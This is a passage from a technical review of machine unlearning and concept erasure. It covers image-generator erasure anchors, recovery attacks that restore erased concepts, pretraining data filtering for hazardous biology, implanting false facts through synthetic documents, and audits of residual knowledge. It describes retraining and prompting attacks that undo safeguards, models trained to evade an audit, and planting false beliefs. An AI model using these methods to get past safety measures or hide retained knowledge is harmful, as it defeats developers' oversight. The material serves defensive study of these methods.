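Bui and colleagues tested how the choice of anchor affects other concepts. They used 25 concepts in five groups, each with one concept to erase and four related concepts. After redirecting each of the five concepts to seven different anchors, they generated 500 pictures per concept and counted how often a classifier's top five guesses included the right label. The examples below show the kinds of anchor for "garbage truck".

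| Anchor | Example | Effect on the forbidden concept | Effect on other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Waste collection vehicle | Weakest erasure | Least harm |
| Close relative (two tested) | Moving van | Effective erasure | Little harm |
| Broader category | Truck | Slightly weaker erasure | Some harm to relatives |
| Unrelated concept (two tested) | Church | Effective erasure | About as much harm as an empty prompt |
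| Empty prompt | – | Effective erasure | Clear harm to relatives |

Using a synonym as the anchor does little harm to other concepts because it barely changes the model. Among the anchors that worked, closely related concepts preserved the other concepts best in all five groups. With every anchor, most of the harm was to concepts related to the erased one, as TIME's formula would suggest. The exceptions were "bell cote" and "oboe", which the original model often failed to draw and which got worse no matter which concept the researchers erased.

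Bui and colleagues then built a method that searches for a suitable anchor automatically. When it erased five of ten kinds of object at once, the classifier's top five predictions still included the right label for 95.6 percent of pictures of the other five kinds, compared with 79.9 percent for the best earlier method and 97.6 percent for the original model. However, its erasure was slightly weaker than that of most earlier methods.

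Sun and colleagues tested anchors on classes from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They erased one class at a time, prompted the edited model for "a photo of" that class, and classified the results with CLIP, a model that scores how well pictures match text. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on nine objects with a different erasure method. The table shows how often CLIP still recognised the erased concept.

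| Anchor | Sun and colleagues, average of five classes | Zhang and colleagues, average of nine objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| Empty prompt | 7.4% | 45.9% |
| Random concept | 6.2% | – |
| General word, such as "sky" | – | 35.6% |
| Chosen for the concept | 4.6% | 0.5% |

In the CIFAR-10 test, the chosen anchors included "dog" for cats and "horse" for deer. They also preserved the other classes best, though only by a small margin (98.7 percent recognised, against 97.9 with an empty anchor). For birds, the empty anchor worked slightly better than the chosen one. Sun and colleagues may have averaged CLIP's probabilities instead of counting recognised pictures. They report 200 pictures per class, so counting would give multiples of half a percent, but the figure for aeroplanes is 6.89 percent.

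The much larger effect in the last column suggests that a good anchor matters more for some erasure methods than for others. But Zhang and colleagues also gave their version a list of neighbouring concepts to protect, so the anchor was not the only difference. Broad concepts were harder to erase than narrow ones. With an empty anchor, CLIP still recognised "dog" in 97.5 percent of pictures but "corgi" in only 17.5 percent.

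Both tests used ordinary prompts, so they measure only suppression.

### Steering away or making the concept unlikely

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) proposes two accounts of what erasure does. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the prompt no longer leads the model to the concept, but the model can still draw it. In *destruction-based removal*, the prompt still points towards the concept, but the model has become unlikely to draw it and draws something similar instead. Despite its name, destruction-based removal can make a concept unlikely to appear without removing it entirely.

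They tested seven methods on ten objects and three artistic styles, using four kinds of test:

- an automated search for inputs that bring the concept back
- visual context, such as a picture with a missing part or one that the original model has begun
- extra noise during generation, which lets the model reach pictures it would otherwise miss
- a record of what the model draws instead as the erasure gets stronger

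RECE repeatedly looks for embeddings that still produce the forbidden concept and edits those as well. STEREO trains against prompts that bring the concept back. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept. Low figures are better in every column except the last.

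| Method | Ordinary prompt | Input search | Picture begun by original model | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD, wider changes | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
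| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful with an ordinary prompt, but the other tests reveal differences between them. UCE and both versions of ESD fit the avoidance account, while gradient ascent is the best fit for the other account. The methods that resisted recovery also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. That damage cannot explain the whole difference in recovery, because gradient ascent scored about 30 percent lower than UCE on unrelated concepts but more than 100 times lower under input search.

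Some methods passed one test and failed another. STEREO withstood the input search, but when the original model had run the first 10 of 50 steps, STEREO completed about a fifth of the pictures. The task vector method also did well against the input search, but it filled in a missing part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* with a recognisable version.

These figures do not measure how much information the edited models retained, because the tests supply some of it. One form of input search learns from 100 example pictures, and a picture begun by the original model may already contain the object's outline. A model that had never seen a church might also draw one with that much help, but Lu and colleagues compared the edited models only with the original. The test with extra noise uses no examples, but it keeps the best of 24 pictures for each prompt. If UCE had an independent 4.4 percent chance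 of failing on each picture, at least one of 24 would show the concept 66 percent of the time. The attempts are probably not independent, but picking the best one could account for much of the increase.

The tests are more convincing as a comparison between methods, since every edited model got the same kind of help. They don't show whether a better anchor would leave less of the concept behind, because Lu and colleagues ran UCE with an empty anchor and none of these studies ran the full set of recovery tests on a range of anchors.

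Most of this evidence also comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. Sun and colleagues tried their method on FLUX.1, a newer generator with a different design. There, 43 percent of the prompts in an adversarial set meant to produce nudity succeeded, compared with at most 5 percent on the older model.

### Traces in the substitute picture

A picture has many features, and some may survive when an image generator replaces a forbidden object, so a viewer can look for traces of the original in the substitute. By contrast, if a language model gives 1947 as the founding year of the World Health Organization, nothing in that answer shows that the right year is 1948.

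Zhang and colleagues found that after a developer erases "blood" from a model, a prompt about wounds and stains can still produce red marks. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) shows a similar failure with Van Gogh's style. The model no longer painted in that style when a prompt named it, but a request for a painting of a starry night still produced it.

Such traces are hard to score. A classifier that looks for whole objects may miss them, while one that responds to texture may count them as a full recovery. The second problem arose in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, an audit of six erasure methods and 13 concepts by Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026). They added signals derived from the original model to the edited model's activations, without changing its weights or the prompt. According to their detectors, this restored the concept in 26 of 28 method-concept pairs for objects and nudity,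 but in only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted material. Some of the resulting images had cat fur but no cat, so these counts may overstate full recovery.

Those counts probably overstate recovery, because Shi and colleagues used the better of two versions of the audit and had already seen some of the test results. In a fresh test of a model with cats erased, the detector found a cat in only 7 of 48 pictures, and in none when the added signal was random. The signal itself also carries information about the concept. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open how much the edited models had retained.

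The substitute pictures can also suggest how the erasure works. In Lu and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent and the task vector method often produced the same alternative from one picture to the next. ESD produced more varied pictures, similar to what the model generates without a prompt. This is only a clue, because a method that redirects every request to one specific anchor would also produce consistent pictures. Those pictures would also show the user what the anchor is.

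Users who type a forbidden name already know what they asked for, so they gain little from learning the anchor. As with language models, the list of concepts a developer erased may be more sensitive. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that the changes to an image generator's weights can reveal that list, even if nobody generates an image.

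## Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

All the methods described so far start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. A developer can instead filter the training text so that the model never sees it, which is the nearest thing to removal. Let S be the secret, D the text that remains after filtering, and M the model trained on it. Training works only from D and some random choices, so the data processing inequality gives

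I(S; M) ≤ I(S; D).

If nothing in the text left after filtering depends on the secret, no attack on the model's weights can recover it. Real filters don't achieve this because they miss some documents and harmless text can hint at what was removed.

### The Deep Ignorance models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a series of language models from scratch to see how well filtering the training data keeps a model from learning the hazardous biology that WMDP tests. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from about 550 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words). The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers and question-and-answer text.

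The filter had two stages. The first looked for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out from papers on hazardous biology. Any document with at least two of them went to the second stage, where a small classifier labeled it as hazardous or not. Filtering all the text took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

The strong version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word list caught. The weak version treated the web pages in the same way but used the classifier in the final phase. In that phase, it replaced the documents it removed with others that the word list had caught but the classifier had cleared, so the model still trained on a similar amount of scientific text.

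A model can get 46 percent of WMDP's biology questions right by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues changed the benchmark to better measure knowledge. They dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that hid the options and checked which of the four answers the model gave the highest probability. Random guessing gets 25 percent on either test.

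| Filter | Web documents removed | Final-phase documents removed | Hazard score, options shown | Hazard score, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did little or no better than guessing when the options were hidden, but they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown. Some of that remaining lead may come from knowledge that got past the filter, and some may come from clues in the options. Extra practice with harmless multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the unfiltered model and one filtered model by about two points each, so the filtered models were not simply worse at the multiple-choice format.

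O'Brien and colleagues report no loss of unrelated abilities. The strong filter's average is half a point lower, a difference small enough to be chance. The weak filter's higher average probably means little too, since nearly all of the gain comes from one reading test.

### How much retraining the models resist

The researchers then retrained the models on the hazardous papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this retraining throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models protected by the best post-training methods, such as circuit breaking. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' hazard scores.

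Deeb and Roger used retraining to test whether unlearned facts were still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues retrained on the subject itself, which even a model with no knowledge of it would eventually learn, so their result shows how much training an attacker has to do.

That is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more. They expect collecting good text on the subject to be harder, and note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. No one knows how much text a real attacker would need.

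### False documents in place of the missing ones

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether teaching a model false information in place of dangerous facts helps more than only leaving those facts out. They had a language model rewrite WMDP's collection of 24,453 hazardous papers in two ways. The mild version changed technical details so that a non-expert would not notice. The strong version replaced most of the content with school-level cell biology and was partly nonsensical. They added each version to the final phase of training for a strongly filtered model.

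Neither version convincingly improved on filtering alone. The false documents slightly slowed relearning when the options were shown, but on the other tests they raised hazard scores more often than they lowered them.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest two explanations. Text full of biological vocabulary may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to spot likely answers without knowing the facts. The false claims also probably never formed a coherent account that a model could learn, because the language model rewrote each paper separately.

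Another possible reason is that the surrogate mapping put back some of the information about which topics belong together that the filter had removed. Each false paper was based on a real one. The mild version left common knowledge unchanged, and the strong version kept the subject of each paragraph. The weak filter also replaced documents, but with genuine texts that the classifier had judged harmless, and this did no visible damage.

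### Whether a model can learn a false fact thoroughly

False documents had worked better a few months earlier. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, April 2025) describes how a team led from Anthropic implanted false facts in models that had already been trained. The team first wrote a detailed account of an imaginary world in which the false claim was true. A language model then produced tens of thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook chapters, and the team fine-tuned the target model on them.

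The researchers used this method to give Claude 3.5 Haiku false information about four dangerous topics. The model still refused to discuss them at first. When the researchers bypassed the refusals, it almost always gave the false information. Its general abilities barely changed, but its score on a safety test fell from 0.96 to 0.90.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. Wang and colleagues built one consistent story for each of a few topics, while O'Brien and colleagues altered thousands of papers across a whole field. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model gave the false answer, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could pick out the true one. A model may give a false answer and still contain the true one. Deeb and Roger found that retraining brought back most of the facts in models trained on wrong answers. Wang and colleagues did not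 run that kind of test on the dangerous topics, but they propose a similar one as a stricter standard for future work.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how deeply models believe facts implanted in them. They count a model as believing a claim if it applies the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged and represents it internally the way it represents true statements. In one example, they taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then tested it on tasks such as writing oven software and estimating a bakery's maintenance costs.

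Across 24 false facts, training on invented documents instilled false beliefs much more effectively than editing the weights directly. Most of the beliefs survived even when the researchers told the model it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. Beliefs that contradicted basic science were less stable. A model taught that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this rule in physics problems, but identified the rule as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

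Slocum and colleagues also implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones, testing them on subjects left out of the probes' training. The probes identified most of the false facts but failed on invented events dated after the model's training data ended, and on three of five dated before. These were the most plausible falsehoods in the test.

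False technical details about a hazardous subject are probably more like the facts that the probes detected. If so, someone with the weights could identify the stand-ins, just as a reader who recognises false names can find the real ones. The probes may have responded to the style of the invented documents rather than to any disbelief on the model's part, but an attacker could use either. Slocum and colleagues did not study whether attackers could recover the original facts.

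A developer who plants false facts also has to consider honest users and the model itself. Wang and colleagues advise caution about using the method outside research, partly because models that come to expect false training data may stop trusting what people tell them. They recommend that a company using it in a widely deployed model tell the model and the public that the training data included false facts, though not necessarily which ones.

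### Where filtering falls short

In tests on labelled documents, O'Brien and colleagues' word list caught about 98 percent of the hazardous ones, so about 2,000 in every 100,000 would still get through. The list also caught a great deal of harmless text. Used alone, it removed 8.42 percent of the web pages. Adding the classifier, set to drop only documents it rated more likely hazardous than not, reduced that to 0.94 percent. By that measure, about eight in nine of the documents removed by the word list alone were probably harmless.

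A filtered model can still use dangerous text that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary, because they could read the facts they lacked. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the supplied text, and models with both protections resisted the attacks best overall. But no combination of protections withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

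O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who already has the paper can read it without a model. The model therefore adds little unless it can explain or apply the material better than the reader could. The weakness may even be useful in a model that runs on a company's own computers, because the company could leave hazardous biology out of the weights and let vetted scientists connect the model to a separate library.

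O'Brien has since warned in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that filtering alone cannot make open-weight models safe, and he worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. He expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models become more capable.

More capable models are also better at inferring what is missing. Some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly, which Anthropic describes as an open problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. A broad filter leaves the model fewer clues, but it also removes more of the knowledge that people need for legitimate work.

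Filtering has been less successful with toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts. When O'Brien's team attacked two of Maini's models, the filtered one resisted retraining only slightly better than the unfiltered one and was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers.

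One hypothesis is that filtering works for knowledge but not for tendencies. A precise scientific fact appears in a small share of documents, and a model that never reads them has no easy way to produce it. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn these behaviors from almost any text or from a few examples. Some exposure to toxic text may even help a model learn what to avoid. The hypothesis fits the results so far, but the models in the toxic-text experiment had only 1.7 billion weights.

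### Filtering by large developers

Large companies filter their training data but publish few details. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered the training data for its open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the big laboratories are "incredibly secretive" about this work.

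In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic in August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on the rest. On a test of harmful abilities, this reduced the models' margin above random guessing by 33 percent, without harming useful abilities. The drop in raw accuracy is smaller. On questions with four options, where guessing scores 25 percent, a model that had scored 34 percent would fall to 31.

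*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests that filtering could become more precise and more effective by targeting individual tokens instead of whole documents. It used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less loss of other abilities. The effect grew with model size, and for the largest models, reaching a given level in medicine took 7,000 times as much computation as it would have without the filter. The models could still learn to respond appropriately to medical questions, which matters because a model that cannot recognise a dangerous subject might fail to refuse questions about it.

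Labelling errors are a problem for any filter. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a method that trains the model on all the data but confines what it learns from labelled dangerous text to a reserved part of the weights, which the developer can then delete. When the researchers removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method preserved more of the other knowledge than filtering did, whether the filter removed only biology articles or neighbouring subjects too. Anthropic has described GRAM, a method with a related aim, but has not tested it at the scale of the most capable models or applied it to any version of Claude.

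Not every developer filters for particular dangers yet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work.

### Teaching a fresh model from a suppressed one

Filtering requires a developer to label the whole training set and train a new model. *Distillation*, in which one model learns by imitating another's outputs, may achieve much the same result with far fewer labels. The experiments in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* also show why a model can retain knowledge while behaving exactly like a model that never learned it.

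The researchers trained a small model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model until their outputs were almost identical. When they trained both models on Korean afterward, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, so the imitation had suppressed its Korean without removing it. A randomly initialized model trained to imitate the same reference model learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model did. The researchers found the same pattern when the skill to be removed was multiplication and division.

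Developers usually do not have a reference model to imitate. The researchers therefore used ordinary unlearning to suppress the skill in the original model, then trained a fresh model to imitate the result. Restoring the skill through retraining was much harder in the fresh model than in the suppressed one, and in some cases nearly as hard as in a model trained on filtered data. Unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01 percent of the training data, and the imitation step needed none.

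This works because the new model learns from the old model's outputs and never receives its weights, so knowledge that stays in the old weights without affecting the outputs cannot transfer. The guarantee is not strict here, because the text used for imitation still included the forbidden material, although training rewarded the new model only for matching the old one.

Training a fresh model is expensive, so the researchers' noise-based method, mentioned earlier, only damages the old weights before imitation repairs them. It sets

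new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise,

where β controls the strength of the noise. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 nothing of the old model is left. A higher α makes the forbidden skill harder to restore but the repair more costly. In the small models, the strongest setting resisted retraining as well as perfect filtering did, with 60 to 80 percent of the computation.

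The evidence for larger models is weaker. With Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, the researchers shrank the weights by a quarter and added no noise. The model became more resistant to relearning but scored 4.88 percent lower on general knowledge, and some other methods made a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as its original training. A company could afford to use more, and many companies already distil large models into smaller ones, so unlearning first might add little cost.

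Distillation also copies whatever the suppressed model gives in place of the dangerous answer. If that model learned to choose any answer except the right one, a perfect copy will also reveal the right one by avoiding it. The damage-and-repair tests on small models used a teacher trained to make every possible next word equally likely on forbidden text. That substitute is the same whatever the right answer is, so a model that copies it perfectly learns nothing about the answer from its teacher.

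## How to audit what is left

The test for removal is impractical for large models, so auditors have to estimate what is left in other ways. They can look for the dangerous information in the model's activations, try to restore it, or compare the model with one that never had it. All of these tests can miss remaining information, and in some, information the tester introduced can look like information the model retained.

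### What the old and new models share

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare a model's activations before and after unlearning. Let Y be 1 if a text belongs to the forget set and 0 if it belongs to the retain set. Let B be the original model's activations for that text and U the treated model's. *Partial information decomposition* splits what B and U together reveal about Y into four parts:

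I(Y; B, U) = unique to B + unique to U + shared + synergy.

The information in each model alone is

I(Y; B) = unique to B + shared,

I(Y; U) = unique to U + shared.

Goel and colleagues call the part unique to B *unlearned knowledge* and the shared part *residual knowledge*. Suppose the original activations carry 0.9 bits about the label, the treated ones carry 0.5, and all 0.5 are shared. Then the unlearned knowledge is 0.4 bits and the residual knowledge is 0.5 bits.

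Subtracting one total from the other gives the right answer only in this simple case. If just 0.3 of the treated model's 0.5 bits were also in the original, unlearning has removed 0.6 bits and left 0.3. The other 0.2 bits are new, so unlearning itself has marked the forget set in some way. Synergy is information that only someone with both versions of the model can get, as with an encrypted message and its key.

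The three equations have four unknown parts, so an auditor must estimate one of them separately. Goel and colleagues estimate the shared part by fitting a linear probe to each model's last layer and training the two probes to predict the label and agree with each other on every text. A pattern that appears in only one model is useless because the other probe cannot match it. The shared information is H(Y) minus the probes' average error, measured in bits.

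They tested five unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. The table gives their results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

| Method | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
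| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained without the forget set | – | 0.002 | – |

The sum should equal the information in the original model, I(Y; B). All five methods started from the same original, so the last column should have the same value for each, but the values range from 0.63 to 0.89. The figures are therefore more useful for ranking the methods than as absolute amounts.

Even the ranking depends on the label Y, which records whether a text belongs to the forget set, not the dangerous answer itself. A model's activations could reveal either one without the other. For example, they could show that a question belongs to the forget set without revealing that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that later audits look at specific sensitive attributes. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained their probes to write out the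 forgotten content itself, which can work even on a model that fails every multiple-choice question.

The near-zero result for the retrained model is also partly due to the benchmark, because both of TOFU's sets are about invented authors. In an audit for dangerous knowledge, the forget set might be virology papers and the retain set ordinary web pages. A reference model that had never read those papers could still distinguish the two sets by subject. If the sets were equally large, the audit would show nearly 1 bit of residual knowledge where there was none. An auditor can avoid this by drawing both sets from the same subject, or by auditing the reference model as well and counting only the excess over its result. Even on TOFU, it is unclear what the probes detect, since the original model learned about both groups of authors in the same way.

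### Does a score predict recovery?

A measure of leftover information is more useful if it predicts how easily the knowledge comes back. Goel and colleagues compared residual knowledge with the success of two known attacks, and found correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning the model on harmless examples and 0.45 to 0.56 for altering its activations. A standard test of whether a text was in the training data had weaker correlations, at 0.39 to 0.51 for fine-tuning and 0.24 to 0.44 for altered activations. Residual knowledge is a useful but incomplete warning, since a correlation of 0.60 to 0.71 accounts for roughly 36 to 50 percent of the variation in fine-tuning success.

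Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, audited 398 published models that had unlearned some of TOFU's authors. They asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author without giving the name, and kept those where the model did not produce the name either. They then estimated which words the activations in the middle and later layers would lead to, and counted how often part of the name was among the top ten. Even a model that has never read about an author will sometimes pass this test by luck. So they placed each model's share, A, on a scale between two fixed points:

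score = (A_treated − A_reference) / (A_original − A_reference).

If the shares are 60 percent for the original model, 10 percent for the reference model and 45 percent for the treated one, the score is 0.7. The median score was 0.69, and 85 percent of the treated models gave more access to the names than the reference model did.

Song and colleagues next retrained a selection of the models on facts about some of the authors they had been made to forget, then tested them on the others. They put the reference model through the same retraining and subtracted whatever it gained. Models with higher scores needed fewer steps to recover (a rank correlation of −0.70). Among models treated with the same method, the score correlated at 0.45 with the amount recovered, or at 0.71 if the audit also looked for words from the answers. But the score predicted which facts would return no better than chance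 (0.504, where guessing gets 0.5). An auditor can therefore use such a score to grade a model, but not to establish that a particular fact is gone.

The two audits produced conflicting results for RMU. It left the least residual knowledge in Goel's test, but in Song's, 83 percent of the RMU models gave more access than the reference model, and their median score of 0.88 was among the worst. The audits measure different things, but the strength of the treatment also seems to matter a great deal. One group of RMU models scored 0.05 and recovered nothing after retraining, while another scored 0.59 and recovered about 70 percent of the facts. An auditor therefore has to test the model a developer means to release, because results from other models treated with the same method are weak evidence about it.

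Song and colleagues also trained models to score lower on this audit. With the strongest penalty, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that came back after retraining rose from 28 to 39 percent. The training had made the names harder for the audit to detect without removing them. A developer who trains a model against an audit can no longer rely on that audit as evidence.

### Restoring a forgotten class

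An auditor can also restore part of what unlearning changed and see whether the knowledge returns. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Suppression or Deletion* with 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. The classifiers were trained on a large general collection of pictures, then on sorting pictures into ten classes. The researchers made one set forget birds and another forget petrol pumps.

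They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at a time, to find features typical of the forgotten class. As the treated model processed a picture, they changed the value of each of these features according to the values that the original and treated models gave it:

new value = treated value + α × (original value − treated value).

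The table shows how often five of the 12 treated models recognised the forgotten class before restoration and after restoration at the most successful of three layers.

| Method | Birds, before | Birds, restored | Petrol pumps, before | Petrol pumps, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the pretrained model without the class | 0% | 99.6% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Train on random wrong labels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
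| Weaken the weights most relevant to the class (SSD) | 1.3% | 48.3% | 0% | 38.6% |
| Train only the last layers further (CF-K) | 12.2% | 27.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Reset the last layers and train them afresh (EU-K) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For both classes, the same eight of the 12 methods went above 80 percent in at least one layer. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress.

The test cannot establish that, because the tester supplies some of the answer. The original model's features for a picture of a bird already encode that it shows a bird. Sharma and Trivedi (2026) checked this in language models in *Representational Inertia* and found that when a tester feeds in the original model's activations, the recovered answer comes from them. Jang and colleagues also set α to 10, where 1 would have restored the original value. A feature that was 2 in the original model and 0.5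 in the treated one would become 15.5. A signal that strong might produce the answer "bird" in a model that knows very little about birds.

The first row of the table makes this hard to dismiss. That model was retrained without the forgotten class, yet restoration worked almost perfectly. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the general collection of pictures, from which the model had already learned features that suit birds. It is also plausible that the added signal produced most of the restoration. Testing a model that had not been trained on birds at any stage could distinguish the two explanations, because restoration should fail if the signal alone is not enough.

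Tests that retrain a classifier on labelled examples raise a similar doubt. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, point out that such examples may teach the model the class anew instead of uncovering what it kept. Their test updates only the model's final layer, using artificial points in its activation space instead of real pictures. Several models that had undergone unlearning recovered the forgotten class. But a model retrained without the class can also recover it to some extent, since features learned from other pictures may be enough to separate it. They therefore subtract the retrained model's result, and only some of the unlearning methods still show recovery beyond it.

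A tester can also retrain the model on material unrelated to the secret. If the secret comes back, that is good evidence that the model had retained it, because the knowledge could hardly have come from the retraining data. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that in networks that had learned logical clauses and then unlearned some of them, training on unrelated clauses could bring an erased one back. The weights consistently moved back along the path they had taken during erasure, which random drift would not explain.

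### Slightly altered inputs

A treated model may match a retrained one on the forgotten pictures themselves and still differ on pictures that are almost the same. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, had classifiers unlearn half of the training pictures in one class. A model retrained without those pictures still knows the class from the other half, so the test is whether the treated model recognises the particular pictures it should have forgotten more easily than the retrained one does. They added faint random noise to each forgotten picture 100 times and compared the two models:

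ratio = P(treated model gives the right label) / P(retrained model gives the right label).

If the treated model recognises 90 of the 100 altered versions and the retrained model recognises 60, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the treated model has kept some information about that picture. On CIFAR-10, more than 7 percent of the forgotten pictures showed signs of this when the changes were too small to notice.

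Gradient ascent and SSD had ratios below 1 even without noise. Hsu and colleagues regard this as more tolerable because the model has at least lost the ability to recognise the pictures, but it is still a leak by the test for removal. After gradient ascent, the model mislabelled 61 percent of the forgotten pictures, compared with about 9 percent for the retrained model, so an observer could identify many of them by the model's unusually poor performance on them.

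Relearning speed can also distinguish models that score similarly on standard measures. NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forgotten pictures with ordinary training on the rest, came within three percentage points of the retrained model on average across four such measures. But it relearned the forgotten pictures in a single pass through the data, while the retrained model needed about 17 passes.

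Hsu and colleagues also found that EU-K leaves a lot of information about the forgotten pictures in the layers it does not reset. This is another possible explanation for the zeros in Jang's table. Those layers may still contain the features of a bird, but the new last layers have never learned to turn them into the answer "bird", so a restoration test that depends on the last layers would miss them.

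Hsu and colleagues prove that some disagreement between a treated and a retrained model is inevitable, even if the treated model meets a formal standard of similarity. The proof relies on the fact that, in a space with many dimensions, a region that fills half the space lies within a small step of nearly every point. So if the two models disagree on at least half of all possible pictures, as the proof assumes, nearly every picture has a close neighbour on which they disagree. The assumption may be true, since most possible pictures are meaningless noise, but relying on it makes the theorem weaker evidence of a real problem than the measured 7 percent.

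Two models retrained separately with the same pictures left out will also disagree sometimes, because training involves chance. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) therefore compares treated models with a group of retrained ones. In many cases, the treated model differed from the group by more than the retrained models differed from one another. An auditor needs more than one retrained model to make this comparison.

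### Why a probe can miss what the weights hold

A simple example shows how a fact can stay in the weights while its trace in the activations disappears. Suppose one weight, s, stores the World Health Organization's founding year, with 1 for 1948 and 0 for 1949. The layer multiplies s by a signal g, which earlier layers set to 1 when a question is about that organisation. The activation is then

a = s × g.

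Suppose unlearning changes the earlier layers so that g is 0 for every such question. The activation is then 0 whichever year is correct, so I(s; a) = 0 and no probe, however powerful, can recover the year from it. The weights still hold the full bit, though, and an unusually worded question or a little retraining might set g back to 1 and reveal the year.

Real models do not store a fact in one weight, but the same reasoning applies: the weights may hold more than a probe finds. Deeb and Roger give this as a reason to retrain the model instead of probing it. A clean result also applies only to the type of probe used, as Simai and colleagues stress for linear probes.

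### Carrying out an audit

An auditor should start by writing down the secret and what access the observer has. The secret should have a known set of answers and a known chance of guessing right, such as "which of these four drugs the clinic prescribes". "Knowledge of tuberculosis drugs" is too vague to test. The observer might see only the model's replies, or might be able to fine-tune the model through a company's interface, download its weights, or also have an earlier version. The auditor should also fix the pass mark before seeing any results. If personal data is involved, there is a legal pass mark too.

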